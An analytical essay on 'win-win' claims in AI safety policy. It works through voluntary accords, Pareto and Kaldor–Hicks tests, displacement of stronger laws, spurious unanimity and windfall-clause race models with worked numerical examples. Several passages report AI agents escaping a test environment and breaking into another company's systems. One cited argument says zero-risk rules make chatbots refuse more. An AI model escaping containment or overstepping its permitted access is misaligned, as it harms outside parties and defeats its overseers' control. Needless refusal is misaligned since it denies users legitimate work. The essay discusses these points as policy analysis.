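# Win-Win Claims in AI Governance: When They Hold and What They Can Hide

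## What does it mean to call an AI policy a win-win?

AI governance is the set of laws, standards, institutions and company promises that societies use to try to steer how artificial intelligence is developed and used. Much of the debate about it concerns a supposed trade-off between safety and speed. Rules that make AI systems safer may slow the companies that build them, and rushing may make the systems more dangerous. Supporters of a "win-win" policy say that it avoids this trade-off because companies keep innovating, the public gets safety, and governments learn what they need to know. Executives, politicians and researchers all make such claims, though they often mean different things by "win-win".

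On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump met leaders of the American AI industry at the White House, where six companies signed a voluntary safety agreement, the September 2026 accord. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, one of the six, appeared with Trump and told reporters, "There's no conflict between innovation, technology and safety," according to Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Five months earlier, Winter and Bullock (2026) wrote in *Radical Optionality*, an essay on how governments should prepare for very powerful AI, that there are "win-win policy proposals" that would reduce risk "without meaningfully impacting innovation".

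### Three claims under one label

The broadest meaning of "win-win" is the no-conflict claim, that safety and innovation never conflict. The low-tradeoff claim is narrower. It says that some particular policies make AI safer with almost no loss of innovation, whether or not the two conflict in general. The net-benefit claim is that a policy is worth having even though it has losers, because the gains are larger than the losses.

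Read literally, Huang's sentence means that AI safety and development never conflict, so a single safety measure that slows development would disprove it. Winter and Bullock claim only that some policies can make AI safer without slowing its development. They dispute the assumption that safer AI *necessarily* means slower AI, and a single working example is enough to refute that. Although the two claims sound alike, Huang's is much harder to prove.

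Huang had said something similar two weeks before the White House meeting, when he told a conference in Los Angeles that panic about AI was creating a false choice between fast innovation and safety (The Straits Times, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang puts Trump on speakerphone while downplaying AI risks*, 2026). The best case for this view comes from his interview with the journalist Ezra Klein, which Dina (2026) summarises in *'Don't ship the product'*. Much of the conversation concerned a recent incident in which AI agents from OpenAI broke out of their test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Huang saw two engineering problems there. Testers have to isolate the agents properly, and developers have to specify which ways of reaching an objective are off limits. In his view, a company that has not solved such problems has an unfinished product and should not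 ship it, which makes safety work a part of innovation that comes before the sale. He said Nvidia puts about 80% of its effort into verification and 20% into design, while most AI labs put 80% into capability, and he expects the labs to reverse that balance.

That is a sensible description of how to make chips, and perhaps of how to make AI models, but it does not show that safety and innovation never conflict. In the same interview Huang said that if labs have no way to contain their experiments, "we have to shut the labs down", and in that case safety would end all innovation at those labs. A lab that reversed the balance, cutting capability work from 80% of its effort to 20%, would need four times its present total effort just to keep that work at its present level. Huang also said that the computing power used for evaluation could grow tenfold. Nvidia might profit from such a change because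 it sells the hardware, but the labs would have to pay for it.

Some of the other executives at the White House that day did see a conflict. *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as he gathers with tech executives* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reported that Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, had called earlier in the month for leading firms to slow down, and that Elon Musk had called for letting safety measures catch up. Anyone who asks for a slowdown on safety grounds believes that the two aims conflict at the present speed. Huang told Klein that no one is pushing the labs to ship untested products, but more than 1,300 lab employees had signed a letter to the contrary, describing intense competitive pressure on each company not to slow down alone. If the employees are right, the literal no-conflict claim is false. The more modest point that a good deal of safety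 work is also good engineering would still hold, but it is already close to the cheap-policy claim.

When LawAI, a research institute on law and artificial intelligence, announced its essay *Radical Optionality* (2026), it acknowledged that security and innovation are "sometimes in tension". It claimed only that some policies add meaningfully to safety without significantly hindering innovation. Winter and Bullock, who wrote the essay and work at LawAI, call the burden of these policies on AI companies "negligible" and expect the real costs to be "measurable in taxpayer dollars".

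That last phrase introduces the net-benefit claim indirectly, because taxpayers do pay. Winter and Bullock defend the spending with an expected-value argument: even if there is a 95% chance that the money for some measure is wasted, a 5% chance that it helps with the most important invention in history justifies the cost many times over. A reader may well accept this. Taxpayers are also part of the public the policy is meant to protect, so as a group they may come out ahead. But Winter and Bullock are arguing that the gains are worth the losses, not that there are no losses.

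### Better off than what, and who is counted

Economists have stricter terms for these differences. A Pareto improvement is a change that makes at least one party better off and none worse off, compared with a stated baseline. If Δᵢ is party *i*'s gain from a policy, with losses counted as negative, the policy is a Pareto improvement when Δᵢ ≥ 0 for every party and Δᵢ > 0 for at least one. A government test that finds a dangerous flaw in a model before release would be an example if the developer is glad to know of the flaw and the public values the repair at more than the test costs.

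A Kaldor–Hicks improvement, named after the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks, meets a weaker standard. The winners must gain enough that they *could* compensate the losers, whether or not they do. If gains and losses are measured in money, the Δᵢ must add up to more than zero. Suppose, with invented figures, that a compulsory safety audit costs five AI companies $10 million each and spares the public $200 million in expected damage. The public could repay the companies their $50 million and still be $150 million ahead, so the audit rule passes the test. It becomes a Pareto improvement only if the companies receive the money. Critics of the Kaldor–Hicks test have long objected that hypothetical compensation does little for the people who lose.

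The net-benefit claim is a Kaldor–Hicks claim. The cheap-policy claim is nearly a Pareto claim, but falls short because of the word "almost". Strictly, a policy is not a Pareto improvement if even one company spends an afternoon on paperwork and gets nothing for it. Winter and Bullock acknowledge small burdens of this sort. For instance, whistleblower protections might bring a few more frivolous lawsuits from disgruntled former employees. Rejecting a policy for that reason would be pedantic, but somebody has to decide which burdens are small enough to ignore, and the people who bear them may judge their size differently from the people who propose the policy.

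Whether a policy is a win-win also depends on the baseline it is compared with. The baseline can be today's situation or what would have happened without the policy, and the answer can differ between the two. California and New York have passed laws that make frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models, publish their plans for handling catastrophic risks. Winter and Bullock observe that these laws essentially require a kind of document that the companies were already producing voluntarily. Compared with that existing practice, the laws cost little and reveal little that is new. But if competition would otherwise lead companies to stop publishing, the laws would cost more and be much more valuable.

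Displacement occurs when one measure lowers the chance that governments adopt another, as when legislators drop a bill because a company has made a safety pledge on the same subject. Winter and Bullock advise readers who favour much stricter rules to support light measures while still campaigning for the rules they prefer. They reason that the most sweeping proposals, such as a treaty against frontier AI development, have no realistic chance in the near term. The advice seems sound for those proposals, since light measures can hardly lower their chances further. It is less obviously sound for a moderately strict law that might otherwise have passed.

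The last term, distributional effect, refers to how a policy's gains and losses fall on different groups. For example, a testing rule with a large fixed cost may barely affect a frontier developer but ruin a start-up. Axios' *Nvidia CEO to Washington* (2026) reports that in July 2026 Huang suggested some companies hoped for "regulations to their advantage", and that critics have warned that Anthropic's and OpenAI's safety campaigns could entrench their market position. Huang has commercial reasons to resist restrictions on AI. Still, his July complaint is in tension with the September slogan, because if safety rules can favor some companies, then some innovators lose by them.

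### The policies in question

Four kinds of policy attract the win-win label most often in the United States and Britain.

A voluntary commitment is a public promise that no law requires a company to make or keep. The September 2026 accord is one. The White House announced no means of enforcing it, and Trump called it "morally binding".

A reporting requirement makes companies give information to a government agency, such as the results of a developer's own safety tests, while a transparency requirement makes them publish it. Companies can give an agency trade secrets and security details that they could not safely publish, but publication lets academics and journalists check the material too.

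A safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models and advises on their risks, such as the UK AI Security Institute or the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

Preemption occurs when a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. Companies gain a single set of rules in place of fifty, but what the public gains depends on whether Congress replaces the state laws it removes. In 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to drop a proposal that would have barred states from enforcing AI laws for ten years without creating a federal framework to replace them.

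### Win-win cooperation in Chinese diplomacy

"Win-win cooperation" is also a stock phrase in Chinese foreign policy, where the winners are countries. Opening the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, China's president, Xi Jinping, urged all countries to follow a "principle of openness and win-win" so that "all sectors and businesses can benefit from AI", according to *Full text*, the official English version of the speech (Xi, 2026). The day before, representatives of 29 countries, including Kazakhstan, Pakistan, Russia and Indonesia, had signed the agreement founding a Shanghai-based World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, according to *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The conference chair's statement, which the Chinese news site Jiemian published in full, includes "enabling win-win cooperation" among the new organisation's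 principles.

The stated beneficiaries are "all humanity", and developing countries in particular. Jiemian's *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* says the organisation aims to bridge the AI divide by helping countries of the Global South develop the technology faster. Xi's promises were fairly concrete: 5,000 places in training programmes and seminars over five years, cooperation centres with regional bodies such as the African Union, and an AI-powered weather-warning system for 30 countries.

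China stands to gain as well. Besides hosting the organisation, it could use the conference to pitch an alternative model of global AI development. DigiChina's *Forum*, a discussion among specialists published at Stanford University, describes the conference as a crucial venue for doing so. The 5,000 training places could benefit the countries that receive them without benefiting every country, since a rival government would hardly count China's added influence as a win. The diplomatic phrase "win-win" also doesn't commit anyone to Huang's view of safety. The chair's statement stresses the need to balance development with security, and innovation with governance, which implies that these aims can conflict. "Win-win" here is a promise about how countries will share the benefits of AI, and it leaves open what they will have to give up for safety.

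### Two costs the label can hide

A deal can be good for everyone who negotiated it and still carry costs that do not show up in the description.

A win-win policy may displace a better alternative. Suppose companies and a government agree on a pledge that all of them prefer to having nothing. If the real alternative was a binding law, and the pledge made that law less likely, the public may be worse off than it would otherwise have been, even though a comparison with the day before the pledge would show only that it is better off.

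The other is a loss to outsiders, people affected by the deal who had no part in making it. Duball reports that Alex Pascal, executive director of the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society at Harvard, said after the September meeting that a race among frontier developers was driving unsafe decisions "whose costs are borne by the American people". Pascal called for legal liability, regulation and a change in the race itself, all of which go well beyond a pledge. Whether or not that whole diagnosis is right, OpenAI's agents caused this kind of loss when they escaped from a test and broke into another company's computers.

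## What must be true for a policy to leave nobody worse off?

People who claim that an AI policy leaves nobody worse off may have left someone out, chosen a baseline that makes the policy look good, ignored later effects, or counted gains that never arrive. The parties may also all support the policy only because they expect different things from it. An invented example helps to distinguish these problems.

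Suppose a government can adopt a light measure, under which large AI developers report their safety test results to an agency. A large developer gains 2 (in units of, say, tens of millions of dollars) because customers trust its models more. A small developer is exempt and gains nothing. The public gains 3 because the agency catches some flaws before release. The government could also pass a strong law that replaces the light measure and requires a licence for every powerful model. That law would cost the large developer 4 and the small one 1, and the public would gain 20.

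| | Large developer | Small developer | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Light measure | +2 | 0 | +3 |
| Strong law | −4 | −1 | +20 |

Compared with today, the light measure is a Pareto improvement. The strong law is only a Kaldor–Hicks improvement, because both developers lose, but its total gain is 15, compared with 5 for the light measure.

### Who counts

Negotiators tend to count only the parties in the room, which usually leaves out others the policy could affect. *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* (Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler, 2014), an economic theory paper about trades with uncertain results, counts a person as involved in a change if there is at least one possible outcome in which the person cares whether the change took place. This holds however unlikely anyone thinks that outcome is. By this rule, Hugging Face was involved in OpenAI's decisions about how to contain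 its test agents well before the agents broke in, even if nobody at either company expected a break-in.

Taken literally, the rule requires analysts to include almost everyone when assessing almost any AI policy, since a bad enough accident could reach anybody. That is defensible, but a table can't have a column for each of eight billion people. Analysts have to group people together, and a group's total can hide losses to some of its members. The public's +3 might consist of +4 for people who use AI products and −1 for independent testers who lose business to the new agency. The light measure would then not be a Pareto improvement even compared with today, although every figure in the table would still be correct.

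Counting signatures does not show whether a policy leaves anyone worse off. Mongin (2015) points out in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* that what people prefer can differ from what is good for them, as when a smoker prefers to go on smoking. What people vote for can differ from both. If people vote strategically, a candidate could win every vote despite being some voters' last choice. Companies also sign pledges for strategic reasons, and understanding those reasons requires looking at what the companies expect to happen if they refuse.

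### Better off than what would have happened

Today's situation is the easiest baseline to use, but it is often the wrong one in politics because other proposals may be on their way. Suppose the strong law has a 30% chance of passing if the government does nothing, and the light measure would cut this to 10% because legislators would feel they had dealt with the problem. An expected payoff is the sum of the possible payoffs, each multiplied by its probability. The public's expected payoff is 0.3 × 20 = 6.0 without the light measure and 0.1 × 20 + 0.9 × 3 = 4.7 with it. The public is therefore 3 better off than today if the light measure stands, but adopting the measure lowers its expected payoff by 1.3.

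The large developer's expected payoff rises from −1.2 to +1.4, and 0.8 of that increase comes from the smaller risk of the strong law. The small developer gains 0.2 for the same reason. In total the three parties expect 6.0 instead of 4.5, so the light measure passes the Kaldor–Hicks test even though the public loses. The large developer could compensate the public for its loss of 1.3 and still be 1.3 better off, but the measure does not require it to.

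Let *p* be the strong law's chance of passing once the light measure is in place. The public then expects 20*p* + 3(1 − *p*) = 3 + 17*p*. It breaks even when 3 + 17*p* = 6, so *p* = 3/17, or about 17.6%. The public is therefore worse off if the light measure lowers the strong law's 30% chance of passing by more than about 12 percentage points.

That allowance depends on how likely the law was to begin with. If its chance was 15% or less, the public cannot lose, because a guaranteed 3 is worth at least as much as a 15% chance of 20. This arithmetic underlies Winter and Bullock's advice to support light measures when the sweeping alternative has no realistic prospect. If the law had a 50% chance, the public would lose if the light measure cut that chance below about 41%.

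A light measure can also make a stronger law more likely. Reports to an agency may give legislators evidence they lacked and give officials some practice. Suppose the light measure raises the strong law's chance to 40%. The public's expected payoff is then 9.8. The large developer is still better off with the light measure, at −0.4 instead of −1.2, because its likely gain from the measure outweighs the added risk of the strong law. The small developer is the only one worse off, falling from −0.3 to −0.4, because the light measure exempts it but still raises the chance of the strong law.

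| Expected payoffs | Large developer | Small developer | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| No light measure, strong law at 30% | −1.2 | −0.3 | 6.0 |
| Light measure, strong law at 10% | +1.4 | −0.1 | 4.7 |
| Light measure, strong law at 40% | −0.4 | −0.4 | 9.8 |

All three parties do at least as well as they would without the light measure only if it leaves the strong law's chance of passing between 17.6% and 30%. That range is fairly narrow, even though the measure looked harmless to everyone when compared with today.

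Displacement is also hard to see afterwards. Go back to the case where the chance falls from 30% to 10%, and assume that the light measure sometimes stops the strong law but never causes it to pass. In 10 cases out of 100, the law passes anyway and the light measure makes no difference. In 70, the law would have failed anyway, and the public is 3 better off. In the remaining 20, the light measure stops the law, and the public gets 3 instead of 20. Observers see a gain of 3 and no strong law in both the 70 cases and the 20, so they can't tell from the outcome whether the light measure stopped the law.

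A company's signature is weaker evidence for the same reason. Suppose the light measure cost the large developer 0.5 instead of earning it 2. With the measure in place, the developer would expect −0.85. That is worse than its position today but better than the −1.2 it had feared, so it would sign.

### The opposite mistake

A critic can just as easily give the strong law too much weight. Saying that the light measure brings the public only 3 when it could have had 20 treats a 30% chance as a certainty. The proper comparison is between an expected benefit of 4.7 with the light measure and 6.0 without it, and for a less popular law the comparison could well favour the light measure.

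In 1969 the economist Harold Demsetz criticised this habit, which he called the "nirvana" approach. People who take it compare the real world with an ideal one and conclude that the real world is inefficient, without showing that any available arrangement would do better. Demsetz was replying to Kenneth Arrow, who had argued that private firms invest too little in research because it is risky, and that government or some other body outside the profit system should therefore finance it. Demsetz answered that studying only the failings of private firms cannot show whether government would do better, and he called Arrow's inference the "grass is always greener" fallacy.

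Zhang (2025), in *Nirvana AI Governance*, finds the same step in arguments for licensing and auditing AI companies. Supporters of these policies describe what is wrong with self-regulation but often don't show that a government agency would do better, given that it may lack technical staff, get its information late and react slowly. Zhang also discusses Demsetz's "free lunch" fallacy, which is to ignore what must be given up to move closer to the ideal. Zhang's example is Article 4 of China's 2023 rules for generative AI, read as a demand for zero risk in what chatbots produce. Zhang argues that such a high standard makes providers overcautious, so users get more refusals. Demsetz's third fallacy, that "people could be different", is to judge policies against a world of better-behaved people. Zhang sees it in demands that AI systems explain their decisions more fully than human decision-makers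 ever do.

A policy that leaves nobody worse off is a free lunch, or close to it, so the free-lunch fallacy is awkward for anyone who uses the term "win-win". In the table, the small developer's zero under the light measure is an estimate, and whoever entered it should be able to explain why it isn't −0.1.

Some of Zhang's argument is open to the same objection. Zhang writes that AI companies under sufficient market forces will voluntarily keep making their systems less risky. Much depends on what counts as sufficient. Zhang says that self-regulation works best where users can see the improvement. Customers can leave a chatbot that gives bad answers, but they have much less reason to leave a company whose products endanger strangers. Comparing a slow, understaffed agency with a market that disciplines companies perfectly is also a nirvana fallacy, because it judges a real institution against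 an ideal one.

Weighting each alternative by its probability corrects both mistakes. A comparison with today alone treats the strong law's chance as zero, while a critic who talks only about the 20 treats it as 100%. Nobody knows the exact chance, and people will disagree about how much a pledge or a light rule reduces support for a law. The break-even point makes this disagreement easier to manage, because in the example they only have to settle whether the chance would drop by more than 12 percentage points.

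### Over what period

The example doesn't specify when the payoffs occur, and timing could change who wins. The large developer's +2 might consist of −1 in the first year, while it builds a reporting system, and +1.5 in each of the next two. It would then be worse off after one year but better off after three. In the fourth year, the small developer might grow past the compute threshold for the reporting rule and start to pay costs that its original payoff didn't include.

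No later date is clearly the right one for judging whether a policy has left anyone worse off. Some economists accept the Pareto principle only for final outcomes, once the uncertainty is over. Their critics reply that no outcome is final, since each has further uncertain consequences, and Mongin finds this reply powerful. He notes that a bridge, once built, redirects trade in ways people may not have thought about when they decided they wanted it.

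Still, some periods are clearly too short. If a measure is meant to prevent a disaster in the 2030s, we can learn little from its compliance costs in 2027 about whether it was worth adopting. The period should at least be long enough to include the effects people supported the measure for, and anyone who calls a policy a win-win should say what period they mean.

### Whether the gains will arrive

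The public's 3 in the example depends on the large developer filing complete and truthful reports. That may be a fair assumption if a law requires the reports and an agency checks them. If the light measure is instead a voluntary commitment that the developer keeps with probability *k*, the public expects 20*p* + 3*k*(1 − *p*). When *k* is one half, the break-even value of *p* rises from 17.6% to about 24.3%, so the public loses if the commitment lowers the strong law's chance by even 6 percentage points. If the developer is sure to break the commitment, any reduction in that chance leaves the public worse off.

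It also matters who gains first. A company that signs a pledge immediately gets goodwill and any relief from pressure for new laws, while the public has to wait for the company to act. Under the September 2026 accord, the public's gains depend on the companies remaining willing to act.

A promise can be believable even if no law enforces it. A company may keep its word because its customers or employees would leave if it didn't, or because it already wanted to do what it promised. In the second case, the pledge adds little, since the public would probably have had the benefit without it.

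Companies face a version of this problem too. Suppose the large developer accepts a costly reporting system in return for a politician's promise that no further rules will follow. The next legislature can still pass more rules. Federal preemption protects companies more firmly than an informal promise, but a later Congress can undo it.

### Agreement that rests on incompatible beliefs

The parties in the example have so far agreed about the facts, but parties in real negotiations often don't. Sometimes they can agree on a policy only because they disagree about the facts.

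Mongin illustrates this with a proposed bridge between two countries. Country L is poor, with old traditions of craft and farming, while its neighbour T is growing fast and modernising. An international organisation will pay for the bridge if the people of L want it. Some of them think L's way of life is backward and believe the bridge will end it by bringing in goods, people and techniques from T. The others treasure that way of life and believe L is too small to interest T's businessmen, so the bridge will bring the poor a little convenience and change nothing else. Both groups want the bridge, but they cannot both be right about its effects.

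Mongin calls this spurious unanimity. He argues that the organisation should not treat the agreement as a reason to build. Anyone who decides on other people's behalf needs reasons, and the only ones available here are the people's own, which conflict. In his view, the agreement leaves open whether the bridge is a good idea.

The algebra is short. Suppose one option brings outcome *c* if some event *E* happens and outcome *c′* if it doesn't, while the other option brings the same outcomes the other way round. A person's expected gain from choosing the first option is

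[P(*E*) − P(not *E*)] × [U(*c*) − U(*c′*)],

where P stands for the person's probabilities and U for how much they value each outcome. Someone who thinks *E* likely and prefers *c* has two positive brackets. Someone who thinks *E* unlikely and prefers *c′* has two negative ones, and the product is positive again. They disagree about the facts and about what is good, and the two disagreements cancel out.

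*Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, 2004) gives another example, in which two gentlemen agree to fight a duel to the death. Each values winning at 1, not fighting at 0 and dying at −5, so each should fight only if he thinks his chance of winning is above five in six. Each puts it at 85% or more. Both therefore prefer the duel, even though their chances of winning cannot add up to more than 100%. The paper's remedy is to respect unanimity only when everyone agrees on the probabilities of the outcomes.

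Even agreed probabilities can mislead if each party has private information. *Bayesian social aggregation* (*Theoretical Economics*, 2024) objects that the 2004 rule can require society to follow a unanimous preference that everyone would drop after pooling what they know. In an example of Mongin's, two people each privately draw a ball from an urn with many black balls and a few white ones, then put it back. Each is asked whether the number of white balls drawn is likely to be even. Each has drawn a white ball, assumes the other drew a black one, and says no. An observer who hears both answers can work out that both balls were white, so the number is even. AI companies and government agencies often know different things about the same model, so their agreement that a rule is adequate may be less useful than sharing what they know.

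### Bets and bargains

People can easily seem to agree on AI policy when they don't. The Foundation for American Innovation's *How I Approach AI Policy* (2025) observes that people in the field mean radically different things by "artificial intelligence". Some expect systems that can soon do all human cognitive work without help, while others think this is impossible or refuse to take it seriously. People who disagree this much may well sign the same document while expecting it to have opposite effects.

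In another invented case, an industry group and a group of safety advocates back a deal under which the government suspends its current safety rules but automatically imposes strict licensing if any AI model passes a specified test for dangerous capabilities within two years. If this trigger fires, industry gets −10 and the advocates get +10. If it doesn't, industry gets +4 and the advocates get −4, because they gave up the old rules without getting licensing. Both sides sign because each expects to gain. Industry puts the chance of the trigger firing at 5%, so it expects 0.95 × 4 − 0.05 × 10 = 3.3. The advocates put it at 80%, so they expect 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 4 = 7.2.

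If both sides used the same probability, *q*, industry would expect 4 − 14*q* and the advocates would expect 14*q* − 4. Industry would expect to gain only if *q* were below 2/7, about 28.6%, and the advocates only if it were above, so no shared probability lets both expect a gain. Using their different probabilities, they expect to gain 10.5 between them, but whatever happens, one side will lose exactly what the other wins. They have made a bet, even though signing it would look the same as signing a real bargain.

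Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2014) turn this into a test. Under their "no-betting" condition, a change counts as an improvement only if everyone involved prefers it given their own beliefs, and there is some single set of probabilities under which all of them would still prefer it. A bet between two traders who disagree about next year's oil price fails this test. But suppose a computer scientist thinks her start-up has a 90% chance of success, while an investor thinks it has a 30% chance but will put up the $1 million it needs in return for half of a $10 million profit. Their deal passes because they would both want it at any probability from 30% to 90%, since its purpose is to move the risk to someone willing to carry it.

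The test is practical because nobody has to find out what the parties really believe. Gilboa and colleagues (2014) imagine a financial regulator that asks the parties to a large deal to produce one set of beliefs under which none of them loses. They are cautious about recommending this as policy, but find the case for it strongest where institutions handle other people's money, since a person who insists on betting on a private opinion can at least claim to be risking their own money. Industry associations and advocacy groups also act for other people, and public safety is among the things at stake in their bets.

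On the other hand, the test is easy to pass. Suppose the deal also spares each side a lawsuit worth 1. Then industry gains if *q* is below 35.7% and the advocates gain if it is above 21.4%, so any probability between those figures passes the test, even though neither side believes it. The parties can also invent a far-fetched outcome in which the deal makes everyone blissfully happy, along with a shared belief that gives it enough weight. Gilboa and colleagues (2014) acknowledge this weakness and say that users must choose carefully which outcomes to include. Their warning matters in AI policy, where people sometimes talk of ending disease or scarcity. One remedy they discuss is to allow only beliefs that lie between those the parties actually hold, which rules out giving weight to an outcome that all of them consider impossible.

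Gilboa and Samuelson argue in *No-betting Pareto under ambiguity* that the test may also be too strict for people who don't have firm probabilities. Many people who negotiate over AI are surely in that position. For them, a failed test is a reason to look harder at the deal, but perhaps not to reject it.

### Agreeing for different reasons

A reasonable reply is that politics could hardly function if people had to agree on their reasons. The best-known version comes from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (Sunstein, 1995) argues that people in legal disputes try to agree on a particular result and a fairly narrow explanation for it, without settling fundamental principles. When they disagree about an abstraction, they move to something more specific. Sunstein considers this an important source of social stability and a way for people with different outlooks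 to show each other respect.

The idea suits AI policy well. Some specialists worry mainly about harms from present systems, such as biased algorithms and surveillance, and others about much more powerful future systems. Their differences may take decades to resolve, if they ever are, and legislators will not wait. Both camps can support limits on autonomous weapons or rules against AI-generated disinformation, but they might get neither if they insisted on agreeing on theory first.

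This is a good defence when the parties' forecasts are compatible but they differ in their values or in which benefit they care about most. Suppose two groups support a rule that developers must report serious incidents to an agency. One wants to find discrimination, and the other wants early warning of dangerous capabilities. Both expect the agency to receive the reports, and each can gain even if the other's forecast is right.

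Mongin would not go even this far. In a second version of his bridge story, everyone knows what will happen: the old way of life will disappear and the poor will live more comfortably. One group wants only the first result and the other only the second, but each thinks the package worth having. Mongin calls this unanimity spurious too, because an observer who endorsed it would have to choose between opposite reasons. That may be right about the observer. But each group gets a package it prefers, and nobody will discover later that they were mistaken about the facts. The agreement therefore seems sound on the narrower question of whether anyone ends up worse off.

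The defence fails for the trigger deal, where each side's gain depends on the other side's forecast being wrong. A simple way to tell the cases apart is to ask each party whether it would still sign if the other's forecast were correct. The supporters of incident reports would, and so would the computer scientist and her investor. Industry would not sign if the 80% forecast were correct, and the advocates would not sign if the 5% forecast were. This test is stricter than the no-betting condition because each party must gain under every party's actual beliefs. It will rule out some reasonable bargains, but a deal that passes it is very unlikely to be a bet.

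Vague agreements can hide conflicting forecasts. Companies and campaigners may all endorse "responsible development" while each expects a different rule to follow from it. The advice to move towards the specific also helps here, because a duty to report an incident within 72 hours is much harder to misunderstand.

It also matters whose interests are at stake. Nehring (2005), in *The (Im)Possibility of a Paretian Rational*, describes three judges who must decide whether a defendant owes damages. The law requires that the defendant had a duty of care, was negligent and caused the harm. Each judge rejects a different one of these points, so all three would deny damages. Yet a two-to-one majority accepts each point, so a court that votes on the points separately must award damages. Nehring argues that unanimity about the result has great force when people are deciding about their own interests,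 but little when they share responsibility for a decision, as judges do. Legislators and regulators who agree on a safety rule owe an account of their reasons because other people will live with the result, while AI companies that agree on a common file format for their own convenience owe no such account.

The same reasoning applies to hopes about displacement. In the first example, suppose the large developer supports the light measure because it expects the strong law's chance to fall to 10%, while campaigners for the public support it because they expect the chance to rise to 40%. The developer gains as long as the chance stays below about 53%, and the public gains as long as it stays above 17.6%. Both gain anywhere in this wide range, so their unanimity isn't spurious. The range exists because the light measure itself is worth 2 to the developer and 3 to the public. If it were an empty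 pledge, worth nothing to either, the developer would gain only if the chance fell below 30% and the public only if it rose above 30%, so their support would depend on opposite predictions about the law.

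## When can safety rules and innovation gain together?

A safety measure can leave companies better off only if it is worth something to them in itself. Two economic models show how a rule requiring more precautions can benefit companies, even though each company is already free to take any precaution that pays for itself. In both models, every company would do better if all of them took more care, but no company gains by taking more care alone.

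### Sharing the prize in a race

In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) model a race between companies to build transformative AI, which they define as AI powerful enough to change most important aspects of life irreversibly. They build on a 2016 model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. Each company has a capability, which is how fast it could develop the technology without precautions, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a company down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that no disaster happens.

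A company gets 1 if it wins without a disaster, 1 − *e* if a rival does, and 0 if there is a disaster. Here *e* stands for "enmity", or how much companies mind losing to each other. When *e* is 0.5, a rival's victory is half as bad as a disaster.

Suppose everyone knows that the leader's capability exceeds the runner-up's by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the runner-up can overtake it by choosing safety just below *s* − Δ. Winning that way is worth about *s* − Δ to the runner-up, and losing is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. The runner-up therefore stays behind only if *s* is at most Δ/*e*, so the leader can be no safer than that if it wants to win. With a lead (Δ) of 0.2 and enmity (*e*) of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60%. Both companies would prefer a safer race, but a leader that slowed down would lose.

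A windfall clause, which Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2020, is a promise to give a share of any extremely large profits from AI to good causes. Bova and colleagues call this share τ. They assume that companies value donated profits somewhat less than profits they keep, so that giving away the whole prize is worth 1 − *d* to them. The promise narrows the gap between winning and losing, which makes overtaking less attractive, and the leader can now afford a safety level of

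Δ(1 − τ*d*) / [*e*(1 − τ)],

up to a maximum of 1. The table continues the example with *d* = 0.2.

| Share of the prize pledged | Chance of disaster | Leader's expected payoff | Runner-up's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 50% | 28% | 0.65 | 0.47 |
| 65.2% | 0% | 0.87 | 0.70 |

The leader promises to give away about two-thirds of the prize and still more than doubles its expected payoff, because it is now certain to have a prize to share.

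The result is even simpler if the companies sign before anyone knows who is ahead. Bova and colleagues' typical race has two companies whose capabilities fall at random between 0 and 2, again with enmity of 0.5. Their formulas give a disaster risk of about 23% without a clause and an expected payoff of about 0.58 for each company. If both pledge the entire prize, the winner gets no more than the loser, so neither has a reason to cut corners and the risk falls to zero. Each company then gets 1 − *d*, which is more than 0.58 if *d* is below about 0.42. Within that range, there is no trade-off between safety and expected profit. The range is wider in more dangerous races. With five companies, the limit on *d* rises to about 0.67, so they would sign even if they would rather have a rival win than have the money donated.

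A company that is already far ahead has no such reason to sign. If its lead is at least as large as *e*, it can be fully safe and still win, so the clause costs it money and gives it nothing back. Bova and colleagues conclude that companies would rarely want to abandon an early pledge once they learned their positions, but their own model seems less reassuring. In the two-company race, the leader is at least 0.5 ahead about 56% of the time, and every such leader would be better off without the clause. A pledge can be a good deal for every company when they sign it and still leave the eventual leader worse off. That leader would also have just won the race, and O'Keefe and colleagues worried that such a company might be powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings against it.

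The result depends on several other assumptions. Every competitor has to sign, so Bova and colleagues suggest a clause that takes effect only once all of them have. The winner has to keep the promise. A disaster has to wipe out every company's payoff equally, since a company that expected to keep its profits would give up less to prevent one. The model also assumes that, although precautions affect who wins, nobody is worse off for getting the technology later. It therefore shows that safety can be compatible with profit, which isn't quite the same as showing that safety can be compatible with speed.

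### Rules for companies that depend on each other

The second model, from Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari's *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025), has two business partners. A "generalist" builds a general-purpose AI model, and a "specialist" adapts it for a particular use, such as medical screening. A regulator first sets a minimum level of safety for one or both of them. The two companies then agree how to split the revenue, the generalist does its work, and the specialist adds to it. Either company can walk away, and then neither earns anything.

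In the simplest version, revenue equals the safety of the finished product. The generalist pays *b*² to bring safety up to *b*, and the specialist pays the square of whatever it adds. If they split the revenue equally and no rule applies, each adds 0.25, because beyond that point more safety would cost a company more than its half of the extra revenue. The product then has a safety level of 0.5.

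Now suppose the regulator requires the specialist alone to reach a safety level of 0.49, slightly below the product's current level of 0.50. The generalist can then do nothing for safety, knowing that the specialist must either reach 0.49 by itself or give up the product. The specialist meets the requirement and barely breaks even, and the product's safety falls to 0.49.

| Rule | Final safety | Generalist's profit | Specialist's profit |
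|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Specialist must reach 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
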